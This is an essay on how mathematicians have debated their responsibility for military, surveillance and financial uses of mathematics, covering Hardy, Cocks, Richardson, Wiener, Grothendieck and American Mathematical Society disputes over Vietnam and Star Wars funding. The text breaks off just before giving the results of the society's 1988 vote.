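# How mathematicians have argued over their own moral responsibility, and what the record suggests about AI risk

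## In what sense could mathematicians be responsible for how mathematics is used?

The professional ethics of mathematics includes the question of how far people who prove theorems, build models or teach the subject are responsible for what governments, companies and armies do with the results. Mathematicians have argued about the use of their work in weapons design, codebreaking, surveillance, policing and finance. The English number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote bitterly in 1915 that people call a science useful if it tends to widen inequalities of wealth or promotes the destruction of human life. He later described the remark as a rhetorical flourish, in an essay reprinted in Hardy and Cain's *An Annotated Mathematician's Apology* (2019).

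The usual accusation against mathematicians is complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a harm that others carry out, by contributing to it, profiting from it or endorsing it. Medicine is the obvious comparison, but a doctor owes a duty of care to a patient, and it is hard to say who a mathematician's patient would be. *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians?* (Müller, Chiodo and Franklin, 2021) runs into this problem when it tries to adapt the doctors' oath. The client who pays for a model is often not the person whose loan or prison sentence depends on it, and that person may not know that the model exists.

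### How mathematics reaches a use

Mathematical work can come to be used through several routes. A mathematician's responsibility differs between them depending on how well the mathematician could foresee the use, how close the work is to the harm, and whether someone else would have done the work anyway.

The most familiar way mathematicians contribute to the use of mathematics is by publishing it. Once a theorem is in print, anyone may apply it without asking its author, perhaps centuries later. The author usually cannot foresee these uses well, but there are exceptions. Chiodo and Clifton (2019), in *The Importance of Ethics in Mathematics*, report asking many mathematicians what a number theorist should do after finding a fast way to split large numbers into their prime factors. RSA, an encryption system that protects commerce on the internet, is secure only as long as factorising is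 slow. A typical answer was that the number theorist should post the method online at once and was entitled to do so. One mathematician added that the people who had relied on RSA would be at fault. Yet the number theorist knows exactly what will break, and can choose to warn the people at risk before telling everyone else, a practice that security researchers call responsible disclosure.

A mathematician who builds a model for a client is more closely connected to any harm it causes, because they know what the client wants it for. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, developed a tool to predict whether an accused person would reoffend, and the prediction helped the police decide whether to offer that person a programme instead of prosecution. Chiodo and Clifton point out that such predictions can be impossible to check. If a court relies on a forecast about the next 24 months and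 passes a 25-month sentence, nobody can find out whether the forecast was right. Unlike a rocket engineer, who learns that a model is bad when the rocket fails, the builder of a sentencing model may never find out, and so has a greater duty to state the model's limits at the start.

In secret work, the employer picks the problem and controls who sees the answer. Clifford Cocks left a doctorate in number theory at Oxford and in 1973 joined GCHQ, the British electronic intelligence agency, where he found the encryption system now known as RSA. His role stayed secret for 24 years, according to *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, an interview in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust. Someone in that position can foresee the general purpose of the work, since the agency exists for it, but can seldom foresee the particular operation it will be used in, and no outsider can check either. The later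 quarrel over the NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, was largely about this kind of employment.

Teaching is the route that mathematicians most easily forget. Science councils and companies pay for mathematics departments partly because they want their graduates. The former student makes the decisive choice, so the teacher is involved only indirectly, but teachers also influence what their students go on to do. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), a set of Cambridge lecture notes, Chiodo asks students whether they would write a reference for someone who wants to do nuclear research for a country at war with their own. Chiodo holds that writing a reference is always a choice, and so is a policy of writing one for everybody.

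A mathematician can lend prestige without doing any mathematics. Chiodo gives an example from a neighbouring field. Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, accepted $525,000 for the laboratory from Jeffrey Epstein, who was by then a convicted sex offender and used his ties to elite institutions to shield himself. Nobody questioned the research that the money paid for. A famous mathematician's name on a company's advisory board can work in the same way, because a buyer who cannot check the algorithm may trust the name. The mathematician contributes only approval, and can hardly claim to be distant from it. They are also hard to replace, because well-known names are scarce.

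### Hardy's argument

Hardy made the best-known case for a clear conscience in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), which he finished in the first year of the Second World War. He distinguishes "real" mathematics, which has permanent aesthetic value, from "trivial" mathematics, which is roughly what a good engineer needs. He counts the work of Fermat, Euler, Gauss and Abel as real, along with the physics of Einstein and Dirac. Mathematics of any sort, he argues, does little harm in peacetime. He grants that gunnery and aircraft design in war depend on the trivial kind, but nobody had found a military use for number theory or relativity, and he thought it very unlikely that anyone would "for many years". He concludes that a real mathematician has nothing on his conscience.

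Hardy's argument rests on an unstated premise that mathematicians are responsible only for their own theorems. Without that premise, his conclusion does not follow, because a real mathematician can also do war work. His closest collaborator, J. E. Littlewood, spent part of the First World War computing range tables for artillery. Hardy knew this, and remarked that even Littlewood could not make ballistics respectable.

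Number theory is the plainest test of the forecast, and Cocks's method directly uses the mathematics Hardy had in mind. The recipient of a message picks two suitable large primes, P and Q, and announces only their product, N. The sender writes the message as a number M smaller than N, raises it to the power N, and sends the remainder on division by N. To read the message, the recipient finds a number P′ such that P times P′ leaves remainder 1 on division by Q − 1, then raises the received number to the power P′. Dividing the result by Q leaves the same remainder as dividing M by Q. The same steps with P and Q exchanged give the remainder of M on division by P, and the two remainders together determine M. The method works because of a theorem that Fermat stated in 1640: if p is prime, a number and its p-th power leave the same remainder on division by p. An eavesdropper who knows only N has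 to factorise it first. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reports that the main job of Cocks's section at GCHQ was to supply secure codes to the British government and armed forces. Number theory therefore had a military use 33 years after Hardy's book.

Another branch of pure mathematics had already been put to practical use before Hardy wrote. In 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski used the theory of permutations, the study of ways to rearrange a set of objects, to work out the structure of Germany's Enigma cipher machine. The American Mathematical Society's *Marian Rejewski and the First Break into Enigma* calls the techniques relatively simple, and Hardy might have replied that only the dull parts of a subject ever prove useful. But if any mathematics that finds a use counts as "trivial", the claim that real mathematics is harmless is true by definition and gives us no information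 about the world.

Relativity is a weaker counterexample to Hardy than its reputation suggests. Einstein's equation E = mc² gives the energy that corresponds to a loss of mass, but not a method of releasing it. Robert Serber, who wrote the introductory notes for scientists arriving at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, insisted in 1992 that relativity "is not required in discussing fission", in a passage that MathPages reproduces. Quantum mechanics is a better counterexample, since physicists needed it to understand the nucleus. Hardy had named it alongside number theory and relativity in "Mathematics in war-time", an essay of January 1940, five years before the first atomic bombs fell. The matching sentence in his book omits quantum mechanics, although he still calls it almost useless elsewhere in the book.

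Cain shows that Hardy did not believe pure mathematics would be useless for ever, though critics often take all this to refute him on that point. Hardy wrote that time might change the picture, and that no mathematician would regret an honourable application of number theory. He misjudged how soon applications would come and how likely they were. Still, a mathematician cannot count on a subject staying useless, and so cannot rely on its uselessness for a lifetime's clear conscience.

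The more modest claim that a theorist cannot foresee every use may still hold. It excuses Fermat completely, but it does much less to excuse a specialist in factorising who works after 1977, when RSA became public, because by then the use in cryptography was common knowledge. The excuse weakens as applications become known, so it has to be judged for a particular person at a particular date.

It also covers only theorems, as Hardy had seen. In the January essay he wrote of the mathematics of the workshops: "Indirectly, we are responsible for its existence." He reasoned that gunnery experts need mathematical training, and that the best training is in real mathematics. The book's chapter on war omits this admission. In that chapter Hardy says that gunnery experts depend on trivial mathematics, and in the closing pages he says his own students' work was as useless as his.

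Hardy's assumption about peacetime drew objections before the book appeared. The philosopher C. D. Broad and the novelist C. P. Snow, who read the manuscript, told him that he dwelt too much on war. They said that science had also given governments new powers of propaganda and of organising whole populations, but that on balance it had lengthened lives, and would have done so even if every war killed ten million people. Hardy accepted the criticism but left the chapter as it stood. The point about longer lives defends science as a whole, but it gives little help to a mathematician deciding whether to build one particular system.

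### "Someone else would do it"

Employers' standard answer to an employee who objects is that someone else will do the work if the employee doesn't. If that is true, an employee who refuses loses their job and the victims suffer the same harm anyway.

Chiodo and Clifton give two replies to the argument "if you don't do it, someone else will". The first is that mathematicians are scarce and take years to train, so a few refusals can stop a project. The second is that the argument is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, "if no one else does it, you will", which they call absurd. This second reply is weaker than it looks, because the employer is predicting what would happen if the employee refused, and predictions of that sort do not reliably imply their contrapositives. Suppose a mathematician would refuse in any circumstances, and the firm has a queue of applicants. The employer's claim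 is then true, but the contrapositive is false, because this mathematician would refuse even if no one else took the job. Taking the contrapositive does reveal a hidden assumption that the job will certainly get done, which has to be checked in each case.

The employer is often right about discoveries. Academic researchers who knew nothing of Cocks found the same system within four years, and Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of the public version of this cryptography, accepted that GCHQ's was a parallel invention. The objector has more power over building and running a particular system. Chiodo notes that a new team may struggle to take over work that the old one will not explain, and that delay can be as good as prevention when a weapon or a software flaw is usable only for a short time. How scarce qualified people are also depends on the task. Far more people could trade on the pricing formulas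 behind the 2008 financial crisis than could derive them, since by Chiodo and Clifton's own account the derivation took deep mathematics and the trading took an undergraduate's understanding.

A person could still be complicit even if the prediction were correct. The prediction bears on whether their contribution made a difference, but not on whether they profited from the harm or gave it their approval.

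### Whose problem it is

Chiodo and Clifton doubt that mathematicians can leave the question of how mathematics is used to managers or legislators, as many would. A manager understands only part of the technical work and may care more about the firm's aims than the public's. Laws come late. For example, the European Union began drafting its General Data Protection Regulation in 2011, and it took effect in 2018.

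In *Is there Ethics in Mathematics?*, the logician Roman Kossak (2025) disagrees with the whole approach. He cares about ethical conduct, but he thinks general ethics already covers any issues inherent in mathematics, and that people learn to behave well from role models, not courses. He also finds the Cambridge picture of the shy, unworldly mathematician "cartoonish"; the Warsaw department where he studied in the 1970s was a centre of opposition to the communist government. On the main point, the two sides are closer than they sound. As Kossak says, the rule against helping people do harm that you can foresee applies to everyone. But applying it to a model requires knowing what the model assumes and where it fails, and often only the mathematician knows that.

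### Professional bodies and forms of response

Unlike a medical regulator, a mathematical society cannot bar someone from practising. The societies that recur in these disputes can publish, give or withhold prizes, choose where to meet and whose money to take, and issue statements.

The American Mathematical Society (AMS) has individual members and an elected council, and its magazine, the *Notices*, has published many of the arguments. The London Mathematical Society, founded in 1865, is its British counterpart, and the European Mathematical Society includes both national societies and individual members. Both printed Chiodo and Clifton's article in their newsletters in 2019, which asks little of a society because it opens a debate without taking a side. The Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM) draws many members from companies and government laboratories, so taking a stand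 against an employer may mean opposing some of its own members' jobs. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), whose members are countries, runs the International Congress of Mathematicians every four years. It can speak for more mathematicians than the other societies can, but only if delegates from rival states agree.

These responses differ mainly in whom they commit. An open letter commits only the people who sign it, so nobody else has to consent. A society's vote also commits the members who voted against it, so such votes tend to turn into arguments about whether the society should take a position at all. A code of ethics sets a standard for future conduct, but it relies on persuasion where there is no licence to revoke. Teaching, as in the Cambridge course, reaches people before they choose an employer.

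A boycott withholds something the target wants, but it can also hurt people the boycotters hope to help. The IMU's 1982 congress in Warsaw was postponed to 1983 after Poland's government imposed martial law, and it still faced calls for a boycott. Kossak and other Polish mathematicians were grateful to the foreigners who came, especially those who, like Ronald Graham, used their lectures to express support for the banned trade union Solidarity. Objectors can also organise an alternative. In 1971, logicians who opposed NATO's funding of a conference in Cambridge held a rival one at Uldum in Denmark. One of its organisers, Janusz Onyszkiewicz, later became Solidarity's spokesman and then served twice as Poland's minister of defence.

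An individual can refuse without any organisation, but must then face the consequences alone. Chiodo compares an employee under pressure to comply to a chess player caught in a fork, who must lose one piece or another and could only have avoided the loss by staying out of the fork. He advises employees to prepare before any order comes by agreeing with colleagues on what the team will not build, joining a union, and saving enough money to be able to leave.

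## What happened when individual mathematicians refused military work or money?

Some mathematicians refused military work or money without the backing of an organisation. Lewis Fry Richardson left the British weather service in 1920 because the Air Ministry had taken it over. Soon after the Second World War, Norbert Wiener refused to give a missile engineer a copy of a wartime paper. Alexander Grothendieck left a research institute near Paris in 1970 because it accepted army money.

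### Richardson and the Air Ministry

Richardson was an English Quaker who applied mathematics to physical problems such as the drainage of peat. In 1913 the Meteorological Office put him in charge of its observatory at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, where he worked on forecasting the weather by calculation. Nobody could solve the differential equations of the atmosphere exactly, so he replaced them with arithmetic on a grid of cells, calculated in short time steps. When war came, he evaded requests to help locate guns from ground tremors. He was curious to see the war but had "an intense objection to killing people" (quoted in Nautilus' *Cloudy With a Chance of War*, 2014). The Office would not give him leave to join a Quaker ambulance unit, so in 1916 he resigned and went to the front in France.

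The Meteorological Office took Lewis Fry Richardson back in 1919, but he resigned again the next year when the government moved it into the Air Ministry. According to Ashford (2004), in *Richardson, Lewis Fry*, he felt unable to work directly for the armed services. He had been measuring temperature, wind and turbulence, which is useful to farmers as well as pilots. He objected to the employer rather than the task, and by that standard even harmless work can make a person complicit if an army pays for it.

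Richardson spent the rest of his working life at a teacher training college in London and a technical college in Paisley, and did his research on turbulence in his spare time. MacTutor's *Lewis Fry Richardson* says this was because his status as a conscientious objector made him permanently ineligible for university posts. That cannot be quite right, because in 1940 he was offered a chair in meteorology, which he turned down to study war.

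Richardson also withheld results. In the late 1920s Graham Sutton, of the British chemical warfare centre at Porton Down, asked him for help in understanding how gases spread through the upper air. Sutton pointed out that no scientist can protect original work from uses he would condemn. Richardson's wife recalled that he destroyed some unpublished research when he realised it might help to spread poison gas.

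His study of war began in the ambulance unit, and he published the first paper on it in 1919 at his own expense. He supposed that each nation arms in response to the other. If x and y are the two nations' levels of armament, the model in its usual form is

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's weapons, a and b measure restraint from cost and fatigue, and g and h stand for grievances that exist whatever the other side does. Suppose the second nation adds one unit of arms. The first then settles k/a units higher, and the second responds by adding another kl/ab units. If kl is smaller than ab, each round is smaller than the last and the race levels off, but if kl is larger, the race accelerates. Richardson measured arms by spending, and Ashford reports that the model roughly matched the years before both world wars. Richardson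 did not think the outcome was inevitable, since the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

He later catalogued wars, riots and murders since 1820 and ranked them by the logarithm of the number of dead. No publisher would take the books, so he issued them on microfilm. Printed editions appeared in 1960, seven years after his death. As a student he had already planned to spend the second half of his life studying living things, so leaving the weather service was not the only reason he did this work. But the Air Ministry is very unlikely to have paid for it.

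### Wiener's letter

Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was willing to do war work during the war. He developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. Such a gun has to aim at where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives, using only an imperfect record of where it has been. Wiener's method weights the past observations to minimize the average squared error of the prediction. The same mathematics is useful for guiding missiles.

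After the Second World War, a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a paper that Wiener had written for the government's defence research committee. Wiener (1947) refused in *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter printed in The Atlantic Monthly. He acknowledged that scholars customarily give information to anyone who seriously asks, but argued that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so "is not a necessarily innocent act". He thought the atomic scientists' experience showed that researchers end up putting unlimited power in the hands of the people they trust least. He also believed that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people, so he felt he had to take responsibility for whom he told.

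He saw that this made him the censor of his own ideas, but he said he would not accept a censorship in which he had no part. He disliked military secrecy and thought that in peacetime it would lead to "the total irresponsibility of the scientist".

The weakest part of Wiener's argument is his claim that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and gave no protection to civilians at home. Missiles that shoot down bombers do protect civilians, and they are closely related to his own anti-aircraft work. His argument is much stronger against long-range nuclear missiles, though a believer in deterrence would still dispute it.

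Wiener admitted that he was withholding little, since the paper belonged to the government, the engineer was free to ask the government for it, and he could "only protest pro forma". He kept his professorship after the refusal, and President Johnson presented him with the National Medal of Science in 1964. In *Pure Science*, an article in the American socialist paper Labor Action, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility", and conceded that critics with lower moral standards than Wiener's reasoned more consistently.

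### Grothendieck and the army's five per cent

Grothendieck rebuilt algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHES), and in 1966 he won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. He left the institute because it had taken money from the French military. Jackson, following the historian David Aubin, reports in *Comme Appelé du Néant* that the institute received this money in some years during the 1960s, and that it never exceeded about 5 per cent of the budget. Gualtieri (2026), in *Survivre et Vivre*, puts the share in 1970 at about 5 per cent.

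Gualtieri writes that the other professors were unwilling to end the arrangement. Jackson gives a fuller account, in which all the permanent professors had misgivings and, late in 1969, insisted that the director, Léon Motchane, stop taking military money. He agreed, but a few months later, when the budget was tight, he accepted a grant from the army minister. Grothendieck resigned in May 1970. He pressed the others to follow, including Pierre Deligne, whom the institute had recently appointed largely on Grothendieck's recommendation, but none did.

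Nothing suggests that the army influenced what anyone at the institute proved. One could even argue that funding algebraic geometry left the army less money for shells. The complaint has to be that the institute profited from the army and lent it respectability. In that case, the size of the grant matters less than the fame of those who accept it, and Grothendieck was the most famous of them.

Grothendieck's position soon became much broader. In June 1970 he told an audience of hundreds at Orsay, near Paris, that mathematical research was itself "harmful" given the threats to humanity. That summer he and other mathematicians founded Survivre ("Survive"), a group opposed to militarism and environmental destruction. He gave the fullest statement of his reasoning in *Allons-nous continuer la recherche scientifique ?* ("Shall we continue scientific research?"; Grothendieck, 1972), a lecture at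 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva.

He said there that he had been asking colleagues why they did research. Most found the question so strange that they hesitated to answer. The most common answer was that they enjoyed it, which had been his own reason, and the next most common was that they had to earn a living. He replied to the first that society does not pay people to play marbles, so enjoyment cannot explain why it pays for science. He had also been astonished to discover that most scientists found research a burden, because they had to produce papers to get and keep a job. In his view, the pleasure of the brilliant few came at the expense of everyone else, including a public taught that only scientific knowledge counts. He concluded that even the most disinterested science had an extremely negative effect, because it lent its prestige to the course industrial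 society was taking.

The fact that researchers cannot say what their work is for does not show that it does harm, and his prediction that industrial civilisation would disappear within perhaps ten to thirty years has turned out to be false. His argument also makes the army's money seem an odd reason to resign, because if all research supports a destructive society, an institute that returned the army's 5 per cent would still be doing wrong with the other 95 per cent.

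Of the three, Grothendieck lost the most, though he chose some of his losses. The Collège de France, an elite institution in Paris, gave him a visiting post for two years. He then applied for a permanent chair in mathematics, but his curriculum vitae made plain that he meant to give up mathematics. "He was rightly refused," said his friend Jean-Pierre Serre, who had arranged the visiting post. The national research agency turned him down in the 1970s because it doubted that he would go on doing research. From 1973 he taught at Montpellier, where he never had a school of students like the one he had left.

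### The case for taking part

The mathematicians who joined the American war effort against Nazi Germany had a strong argument for doing so. From late 1942 the Applied Mathematics Panel, a government body led by the mathematician Warren Weaver, contracted university groups to work on problems such as aerial gunnery, bombing accuracy and shock waves. One of its best-known contributors was Abraham Wald, a Jewish statistician who had fled Austria in 1938. The Nazis murdered most of his family. Asking Wald to refuse military work would have meant asking him to leave the defeat of Germany to others.

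Wald worked on a method for estimating which parts of an aircraft were most vulnerable. The armed services could count bullet holes only on the planes that came back. If enemy fire lands evenly over a plane and the survivors have few holes in the engines, planes hit there probably did not return, so the engines need the armour. The advice protected aircrew, but some of those crews were bombing cities, so it is hard to classify such work as either saving lives or taking them.

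War work also produced tools that were useful in peacetime. Wald's sequential analysis lets an inspector judge a batch of shells without fixing the number of tests in advance. After each test the inspector updates a ratio, the probability of the results so far if the batch is bad divided by their probability if it is good. Suppose a good batch has 1 per cent duds, a bad one has 5 per cent, and the inspector will tolerate a 5 per cent chance of either mistake. Each dud multiplies the ratio by 5 and each sound shell multiplies it by about 0.96. The inspector rejects the batch if the ratio rises above 19 and accepts it if the ratio falls below 1/19. Two duds at the start are therefore enough to reject a batch, and 72 sound shells at the start are enough to accept it. The method often halved the number of tests, and drug trials and factories later adopted it. This benefit cannot justify the war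 work by itself, because a peacetime manufacturer could have paid for the same theorem.

John von Neumann is a harder case because he continued military work after Germany and Japan had surrendered. Born in Budapest, he had lived briefly under Hungary's communist government of 1919, and he told a Senate committee in 1955 that he was violently anti-communist and more militaristic than most people. He helped design the implosion mechanism of the plutonium bomb. In 1953 and 1954 he chaired the committee that urged the United States to speed up development of its long-range nuclear missiles, the kind of weapon Wiener had wanted no part in. The argument for the missiles was that an enemy who expects retaliation will not attack. No one has fired a nuclear missile in war since, as deterrence predicts, but that could also be luck.

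A mathematician who wants to restrain a military programme from inside needs both access and a wish for restraint, and the selection of advisers tends to favour people who already agree with the programme. This weakens the common argument that if the scrupulous leave, the unscrupulous will make the decisions. Von Neumann had so much influence that near the end of his life the defence secretary and the military chiefs gathered round his hospital bed for advice, but he used that influence to get weapons built faster. The members of the Applied Mathematics Panel mostly answered technical questions from the services, which gave them little say over how the answers were used.

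### What one refusal can change

Refusal was a poor way to keep knowledge from the military. Wiener's main wartime report on prediction, dated February 1942, came out as an ordinary book in 1949, according to the references in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015). In his letter, Wiener did not identify the paper the engineer wanted, but if it was this report, anyone could buy it two years after his letter.

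Richardson's departure did not keep the military out of numerical forecasting either. His one trial forecast was badly wrong, predicting a pressure rise of 145 hectopascals in six hours on a day when the barometer was steady. Lynch (2011), in *The Emergence of Numerical Weather Prediction*, reports that when a computer repeated the calculation with the noise in the initial data removed, it gave a fall of 0.9 hectopascals. The method was sound but needed better data and faster machines, so his absence probably delayed it very little. Von Neumann set up a project to forecast weather by computer in 1946. Its first forecasts ran in 1950, three years before Richardson's death, on ENIAC, a machine built for the US Army.

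The results he destroyed are the most likely exception. Unlike Wiener's paper, they existed nowhere else, so Porton Down would have had to rediscover them. Nobody can now tell how long that took, or whether the results mattered. Still, an author has far more control over an unpublished result than over one that someone else already has a copy of.

Refusal worked better as a public signal, at least for Wiener. He sent his letter to other scientists so that they could make "their own independent decisions", and a national magazine printed it. Decades later, an engineering journal on technology and society dedicated a special issue to him. It is harder to find people who turned down a contract because of what he wrote, and the continued attention to the letter is stronger evidence that people admired his refusal than that they followed his example.

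Grothendieck was better placed than almost anyone to test whether one mathematician's example could persuade others. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in Nice in September 1970, which drew nearly three thousand people, he handed out pamphlets during the prize speeches. About three hundred people came to a discussion of his group, Survivre. It gained four members and 1,300 francs, according to Winfried Scharlau's biography, in *Chapter 5. After resigning from the IHES, 1970*. He also challenged the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin, whose lecture had used one aircraft pursuing another as an example. Pontryagin answered that all mathematics could have military uses, so mathematicians could not concern themselves with applications. Hardy had excused pure mathematicians for the opposite reason, that real mathematics had no such uses. Pontryagin ignored how much easier some uses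 are to foresee than others, and he had named this one in his own lecture.

Grothendieck had more success outside mathematics. Sales of Survivre's magazine rose from 1,300 copies in January 1971 to 12,500 in 1972, according to the French activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre, and Survivre helped start a French ecological movement critical of science. Grothendieck told the CERN audience that his mathematical knowledge had never helped him in this work, but that his name brought invitations. He would lecture on mathematics only if his hosts also arranged a political debate, and up to then no department had refused. But the group depended heavily on him, and Jackson writes that it petered out when he left Paris in 1973.

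Grothendieck had less success working with people who already shared his views. The IHES professors had won their promise in 1969 by making the demand together, and once he resigned, he could no longer use resignation as a threat. In 1972 Pierre Cartier and other mathematicians who disliked NATO's funding of a summer school in Antwerp negotiated for a NATO representative to come and defend the funding in public. Grothendieck, who knew nothing of this, took over the podium on the opening day to denounce the funding, and the representative cancelled. Cartier thought most of the audience had been on Grothendieck's side.

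## Would a mathematical society take a position on war?

A learned society can speak for thousands of mathematicians, which neither Wiener nor Grothendieck could do. In a 1977 preface, available on the website of the Canadian group Science for Peace, the American mathematician John Lamperti wrote that the key word to add to Wiener's statement was "organize". Opponents of the Vietnam War, and later of President Reagan's missile defence programme, tried to organise through the AMS. They had to persuade colleagues who relied on military grants and many others who thought a mathematical society should take no position on war.

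### The Vietnam years

As the Vietnam War escalated in the mid-1960s, 400 mathematicians paid for announcements in the society's magazine, the *Notices*. They urged readers to see themselves as "responsible for the uses to which your talents are put" and said this responsibility "forbids putting mathematics in the service of this cruel war". The magazine printed the appeal next to advertisements for jobs in war work, according to Peace Magazine's *Chandler Davis retires from a career that has spanned science-fiction writing, mathematics*.

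*Mathematicians Confront Political Tests* describes how the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned Chandler Davis, one of the signatories, and other mathematicians in 1954 because it suspected them of being communists. Davis refused to answer, lost his post at the University of Michigan and went to prison for contempt of Congress. He then made his career in Toronto. The committee also summoned Lee Lorch, who taught at Fisk University in Nashville. Both men were still arguing about politics inside the AMS more than thirty years later.

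In January 1969 opponents of the war brought their case to the society's annual business meeting. The official report, *The Annual Meeting in New Orleans* (1969), estimates that close to a thousand people attended. Some members were indignant that the society planned to meet in Chicago that April, because the city's police had beaten antiwar demonstrators during the Democratic Party's convention the previous summer. The executive committee had decided in December that its contract with a Chicago hotel was binding. Lorch proposed asking the committee to move the meeting anyway. His resolution passed, and the society met in Cincinnati instead.

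Ed Dubinsky, of Tulane University, then introduced five resolutions. In the first he called classified research "a contradiction in terms", since science needs open channels of information, and recommended that members disengage from it. In the second he urged members to put their abilities to work for peace and to stay out of anything meant mainly for war. He also proposed that the *Notices* accept letters on issues that concerned members as citizens, and he asked for two committees, one on the upheaval in universities and one of black and third world mathematicians to study why North American universities had so few of them. Other members seconded the resolutions, which had to wait for a later meeting.

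Dubinsky's first two resolutions would have set a standard for every member's working life, whereas Lorch's required only a change of hotel. Dubinsky's two had little visible effect on how mathematicians behaved. Davis (1987), in *Mathematicians Challenge Military Funding*, recalled that military money was not an issue in the following decade, and that most mathematicians who did no military work considered it a matter for the individual. Tulane dismissed Dubinsky later in 1969. In March 1991, Davis and a former president of the American Mathematical Society were still asking its council to take up his case (*Minutes of the Council*, 1991).

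Radical and antiwar mathematicians also had their own caucus, the Mathematics Action Group, which met alongside the society's conferences. Its most lasting product, the Association for Women in Mathematics, had little to do with war. The association began in 1971 at a meeting of the group in Atlantic City, when Joanne Darken of Temple University suggested that the women in the room stay behind and form their own caucus.

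The American Mathematical Society's rules made it hard for a crowded meeting to commit absent members to a position. The society's *Minutes of the Council* for August 1991 quotes bylaws that let a business meeting take final action only on matters that everyone present agreed to consider or that the whole membership had been told about in advance. The one exception required a recommendation from the council and the consent of four-fifths of those voting. The council itself could speak for the society on laws, government policies and other matters affecting "the status of mathematics or mathematicians", but normally only with the votes of two-thirds of its entire membership, after a month's notice and another month's wait. By 1974 the council had also resolved that anyone attending a business meeting must be willing to identify themselves as a member. The society has a committee that reviews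 what it calls "quasipolitical" motions before they reach a meeting but cannot block them.

### The bombing in Madison

Before dawn on 24 August 1970, a week before the congress in Nice where Grothendieck handed out his pamphlets, four men blew up a van full of explosives at the University of Wisconsin in Madison. Their target was the Army Mathematics Research Center, which the US Army funded. The bomb killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist with no connection to the centre who was working overnight in the same building. It injured three other people and wrecked much of the physics department.

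Mathematicians and protesters had seen the centre very differently. According to Davis, most mathematicians found it a convenient source of a semester's pay, and many who took the money did no weapons-related work. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, thought the centre was deeply involved in the war. Its *Calculus for Conquest* describes public hearings that students held in the autumn of 1969, until the director, J. Barkley Rosser, stopped his staff from taking part. Rosser refused to release the centre's 1967 annual report, then after criticism published a version without sections that the group says linked the centre to research on the "electronic battlefield". The group's account is openly partisan, but Rosser's secrecy made it difficult for outsiders to check who was right.

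One of the bombers, Karl Armstrong, pleaded guilty. Science for the People's *The Struggle Against Army Math* quotes him as saying that he had acted "out of a sense of moral responsibility" to cripple an illegal war, and that doing nothing would have been "criminally irresponsible". He and Wiener both believed that a person who foresees a harm must do something about it. But Wiener only withheld his own cooperation, whereas Armstrong's protest harmed other people, including a man who had no part in anything the army did.

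The killing turned many people in Madison against the militant wing of the antiwar movement and gave the centre's defenders an answer to any critic. The centre survived and later dropped the word "Army" from its name. Davis wrote about the centre in 1987 as a lifelong opponent of militarism but did not mention the bombing. The mathematicians who raised the issue of military funding again in the 1980s used essays, petitions and ballots, and asked for much less than Dubinsky had.

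### Pentagon money in the 1980s

Under Reagan, the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian source of research grants, was tight while military budgets grew quickly. William Thurston, a geometer who had won the Fields Medal in 1982, became the best-known critic of the resulting shift toward military funding. He wrote in *Military funding in mathematics* (1987) that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had built up a $10 million mathematics programme within two or three years. Another million or so came from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Thurston objected that the change was moving support from basic to applied research. The profession's leaders answered that by cooperating with DARPA, mathematicians could eventually fix the programme's problems.

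An incident in New York gave both sides some evidence. Researchers in dynamical systems, the study of how things change over time under fixed rules, met there to present their plans. Some thought the meeting was a scientific workshop, but the military funders regarded it as a briefing on how their money would be spent and closed it to specialists without grants. Part of the money came from a joint project of DARPA and the CIA. The AMS council passed what Davis called a stiff resolution, though nobody gave up a grant. The CIA's name then came off the project, and DARPA spread its money over more specialties and gave vague assurances about open meetings. The programme improved, as the leaders had predicted, but only after a public complaint.

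Some mathematicians had already acted without the society. In 1985, 60 per cent of Princeton's mathematics faculty, along with most of its physicists, had pledged not to seek or accept SDI money, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*. Early in 1986 a group that included past and present officers of the AMS drafted two motions for the whole society, one to refuse any involvement in SDI and the other to seek a larger share of civilian funding. More than 400 people co-sponsored the motions, neither of which called for an end to military grants.

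As a compromise, the leadership's science policy committee proposed that the AMS should not discourage members from joining any federal research programme, but should "neither encourage nor actively facilitate" work on SDI. The American Mathematical Society's *January 1987 Council Minutes* (1987) show little agreement even on this proposal. The policy committee passed it by five votes to one, with three abstentions. The executive committee voted three to two in favour, one short of the four votes needed. The council argued over the wording and sent the proposal back by 17 votes to 12. Two days later the business meeting debated the two original motions, but because of the rule on notice it could only recommend them for the summer. The AMS then decided to ask all its members.

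### The referendum of 1988

In January 1988, AMS members voted by ballot on five motions. The first stated that many scientists considered SDI "incapable of achieving its stated goals and dangerously destabilizing", and that universities and professional bodies gave it "a spurious scientific legitimacy" by taking part. It proposed that the AMS "lend no support to the Star Wars program". In particular, AMS representatives would not seek SDI research money or act as go-betweens for agencies and applicants.

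The second motion expressed concern about "the large proportion of military funding of mathematics research". It said the military tended to fund narrow programmes and bypass peer review, which "may skew and ultimately injure mathematics in the United States". It asked the society's representatives to work towards increasing both total funding and the non-military share.

The other three motions were about how federal agencies should distribute money. The third asked them not to let large teams crowd out individual researchers, and to support as many individuals as a 1984 national report on mathematics had recommended. The fourth urged them to fund "a balanced proportion of basic research". The fifth asked them to invite proposals "openly and broadly" and to have a varied group of experts judge the proposals' merits. The American Mathematical Society's *April 1988 Council Minutes* (1988)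 give the results.

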